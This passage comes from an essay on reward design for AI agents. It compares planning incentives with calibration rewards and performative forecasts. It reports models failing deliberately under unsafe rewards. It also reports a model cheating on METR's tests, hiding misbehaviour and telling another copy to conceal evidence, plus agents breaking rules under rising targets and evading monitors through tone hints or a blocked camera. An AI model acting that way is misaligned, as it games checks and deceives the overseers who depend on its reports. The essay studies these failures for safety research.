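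The two groups were solving different problems. A chatbot that makes a false claim about a television cheats in one step, and showing the customer the outcome exposes it. An agent that shapes an early step so that a later one scores well is harder to catch because the outcome looks good. The agent with the slow program is an example of the second problem, so the objection to hindsight applies to it.

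An agent trained on approval won't learn a plan that is excellent but surprising, because the overseer has to recognise a good plan before it has worked. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, that baffled experts until it won the game. They don't recommend their method for today's systems, whose mistakes they consider limited, and would rather see better monitoring first.

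### Models that state their own confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions and say how likely each answer was to be right. Their reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the repaired scoring rule for the developer and her project, with a right answer in place of a successful project. An honest model with a chance *p* of being right expects a reward of *p*², just as the developer did, so it always gains by improving its chances. The condition in their proof also matches the one found by Shi and colleagues. With a squared-error penalty, the bonus for a right answer has to be at least 1.

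The usual alternative, rewarding correct answers and ignoring confidence, is a piece rate. It has the weakness Weitzman saw in piece rates, because it does not reward good forecasts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several texts, a model trained this way answered 63.0 percent correctly, but its stated confidence was off by 37 percentage points on average. The mixed reward cut that gap to 3 points and left accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1 percent. On mathematics problems, the gap fell from 26 points to 10, again with little loss of accuracy. On question sets unlike the HotpotQA training data, it fell from 46 points to 21, which is still large.

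The weights matter a good deal. A model with a 25 percent chance of answering a question correctly can try honestly and state 25 percent confidence, or it can give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which always earns 0.

| Reward rule | Honest attempt, 25% chance | Deliberately wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 0.25 | 0 |
| Correct, minus squared error | 0.06 | 0 |
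| Correct, minus twice the squared error | −0.13 | 0 |
| Correct, plus logarithmic score | −0.31 | 0 |
| Minus squared error only | −0.19 | 0 |

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule, but its penalty for misplaced confidence has no upper limit, so no fixed bonus can outweigh it in every case. With a bonus of 1, deliberate failure brings a higher expected reward unless the model has at least about a 65 percent chance of being right.

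Damani and colleagues saw a model fail deliberately in a toy task. It had to guess which of five options would be drawn next after seeing at most five earlier draws, and it could decline by giving an invalid answer. When trained on the logarithmic version of the reward, it declined nearly every time and reported zero confidence, so its accuracy was zero but its forecasts were perfect. With the squared-error version, it guessed right 34.4 percent of the time. But the logarithmic version doesn't always lead to deliberate failure, since a model trained on it for HotpotQA showed no sign of this and reached 59.5 percent accuracy.

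Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that on practical sets of questions, models trained with unsafe rewards deliberately answered some questions wrong so that their low confidence would be accurate. Models trained with safe rewards resisted this. They prove that the squared-error penalty is safe only if its weight is no greater than that of the bonus. A developer who gives the penalty twice the weight of the bonus to get better forecasts therefore rewards failure on every question the model has less than an even chance of answering correctly. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a later training method that keeps the two weights equal.

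In all these experiments, someone else chose the question. An agent that chooses its own target can exploit even the repaired rule. Suppose it is certain it can make the program 10 percent faster and has a 70 percent chance of making it 30 percent faster. If success means keeping its promise, its expected reward is 1 for promising the smaller gain and 0.49 for promising the larger. The agent therefore reports its confidence honestly but recommends the smaller gain. To prevent this, the first part of the reward has to depend on the speed gained rather than on whether the agent kept its promise, just as the piece-rate part of the Soviet formula paid for output.

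Hathidara's household agent is only a partial test of such rewards for doing work rather than answering questions, because it was assigned its tasks and couldn't choose easy ones.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Even an agent that does no work can change a result by publishing a forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy assumed the forecaster could not influence the event when he set out the theory of scoring rules in 1956. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption and calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have reacted to it.

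One of their examples is a newspaper's AI system that forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, which readers use when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose that every 10 points in the forecast add 2 points to the chance of a run, and that the fixed point, where the forecast equals the real chance, is 30 percent. Under Brier's rule, the system scores best by forecasting 23 percent, when the real chance is then about 29 percent. It forecasts too low because a lower forecast makes a run less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

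The distortion grows with the system's influence. If every 10 points in the forecast add 5 points to the chance of a run, the best-scoring forecast is zero, although the real chance is then 15 percent. This dishonest forecast at least calms depositors. At a weaker bank, where a forecast of 70 percent would be accurate, the best-scoring forecast is 100 percent, which raises the chance of a run to 85 percent.

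Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate after people react to it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common. These results come from theory and a toy simulation, not a trained model, and they assume the forecaster knows exactly how people will react. Hudson lists inflation, crime and health care among the areas where forecasters might push events towards more predictable outcomes.

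A developer can weaken the incentive by choosing a different scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if an event has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence is limited, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest. They also show that no rule can do this for three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, added audits to a similar model and found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate.

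The developer can also change the training by collecting the outcomes that followed earlier forecasts, treating them as fixed, and training the next version to predict them. The model is then not rewarded for having moved an outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeating this leads to honest or nearly honest forecasts, but it doesn't ensure a good outcome. In their version of the bank example, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each be accurate once published, so honesty alone would not lead the system to choose the first.

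### Agents that pursue the measure

The experiments so far used small models or simple tasks, but there is also evidence from a leading model doing long software tasks. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

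The model cheated often enough to distort METR's estimate of its *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these figures reliable.

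This supports the prediction about neglecting what the grader leaves out, and to some extent the one about misreporting, since METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour. It doesn't test the prediction about modest recommendations, because METR set the tasks. METR acknowledges that the rate may depend on the prompts and the wording of the tasks. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

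Pressure to meet a target can lead models that otherwise follow the rules to break them. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), eight language models worked in simulated economies under a target that rose every ten periods. In one economy, none of them broke the rules while they could meet the target legally. Once they couldn't, the average violation rate rose to 87.5 percent, and it was 84.0 percent after the next increase in the target. Without a rising target, the rate remained at zero. In another economy, five models paid illegally low wages in 46.7 to 100 percent of cases in the last phase, while the other three never did.

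That resembles Riazan more than a ratchet, because the researchers raised the target on a fixed schedule and an agent could not keep it low by holding back. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) concerns spending limits that the researchers impose on coding agents, rather than budgets that the agents negotiate. There seem to be no experiments yet in which a language model negotiates its own budget or faces a higher target because it did well.

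An experiment to test for this gaming wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could give an agent programs to speed up and reward only the speed, to measure how much it can improve them. They could then train a second copy, rewarding it for how closely the actual speedup matches the one it promised, and see whether it promises less over time, whether it stops work once it reaches the promised speedup, and how soon these behaviors appear.

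### Copies and logs

A developer can check whether an agent is holding back by running two copies of it on the same task. If one copy, rewarded for matching its forecast, promises a 10 percent improvement and delivers it, while another, rewarded for speed alone, achieves 30 percent, the first copy held back. This test would be impossible with people, since a Soviet planner could not run the same factory twice, once with an honest manager. The method fails if the agent can tell that it is being compared, and METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the environment in which it was being tested.

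Using many copies of one model can also make gaming worse, because a habit from training is likely to appear in all of them. A bad incentive affects a human group less evenly, since some people are honest and some are cautious. Averaging the copies' forecasts won't remove a shared bias, and a target based on the other copies' results will be as low as those results.

Copies of an agent may also cover for one another. OpenAI told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of its misbehaviour. Large Soviet frauds depended on trust that officials had built up over years, but the loan experiment suggests that cooperation can arise with less, since the agent learned to pass hints to a frozen model that was no longer learning.

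Developers can read an agent's logs, including the reasoning many models write out before they act, whereas auditors never had such a record for factory directors. METR had access to this reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol and approves of OpenAI's policy of not training on it, because a model that loses reward for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out.

The loan experiment shows that a complete log can still mislead. The monitor saw every word, but the agent hinted at nationality through its tone. The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the hiding, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the agent still only hinted at it. They found the hints by changing only the nationality on an application and checking whether the decision changed. A developer can easily repeat that kind of test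 thousands of times.

### Human remedies as training choices

Most of the remedies tried on people have a counterpart in training, although researchers have tested some much more than others.

| Remedy for people | Training choice | What researchers have tried |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line pay | Reward the result and ignore the recommendation | Common practice for questions with checkable answers; left the model overconfident in Damani and colleagues' tests |
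| Truth-inducing pay | Reward the result, minus a penalty of no greater weight for misplaced confidence | Worked for Damani and colleagues on questions chosen by others |
| Waiting to see whether gains reverse | Rate the work after its later effects, real or simulated | Liang and colleagues, for advice only |
| Removing the link to later targets | Train each step or episode on its own reward | Farquhar and colleagues, in three small environments |
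| Audits | Use separate tests and read the logs | METR found cheating this way; Farquhar and colleagues' agent evaded a log monitor |
| Separation | Let one model forecast and another do the work | Mostly theory |

In Farquhar and colleagues' third environment, an agent in a simple grid had to push one block into a hole while a camera monitored it. The episode ended when the camera detected a block going in, so an agent that first pushed a block in front of the camera could score twice. Agents trained on only the next reward, with guidance about which moves were useful, did the task as intended. Those trained to look further ahead learned to block the camera. When the guidance was poor, though, agents had to look further ahead to do the task at all.

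Forecasting and delivery would be simple to separate. One model recommends a change, carries it out and is rewarded for the speed gained. Another reads the recommendation, forecasts the result and is rewarded for accuracy under a proper scoring rule. The first gains nothing from a low forecast, and the second can't change the code to make its forecast come true. But they aren't really separate if both are copies of the same model, or if a developer later trains them on a shared reward. The forecaster would also need to withhold its forecast from the worker until the work is done, since the worker might treat it as a target.

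Straight-line pay and separation both require a direct measure of the result. A grader can time a program, but the results of many recommendations, such as whether a company should enter a new market, are harder to measure. In those cases, developers may be tempted to reward the agent when the outcome matches its own forecast, because the match looks like an objective score and no other is available. The main alternative is then approval in advance, which depends on an overseer who can tell an ambitious plan from an easy one.
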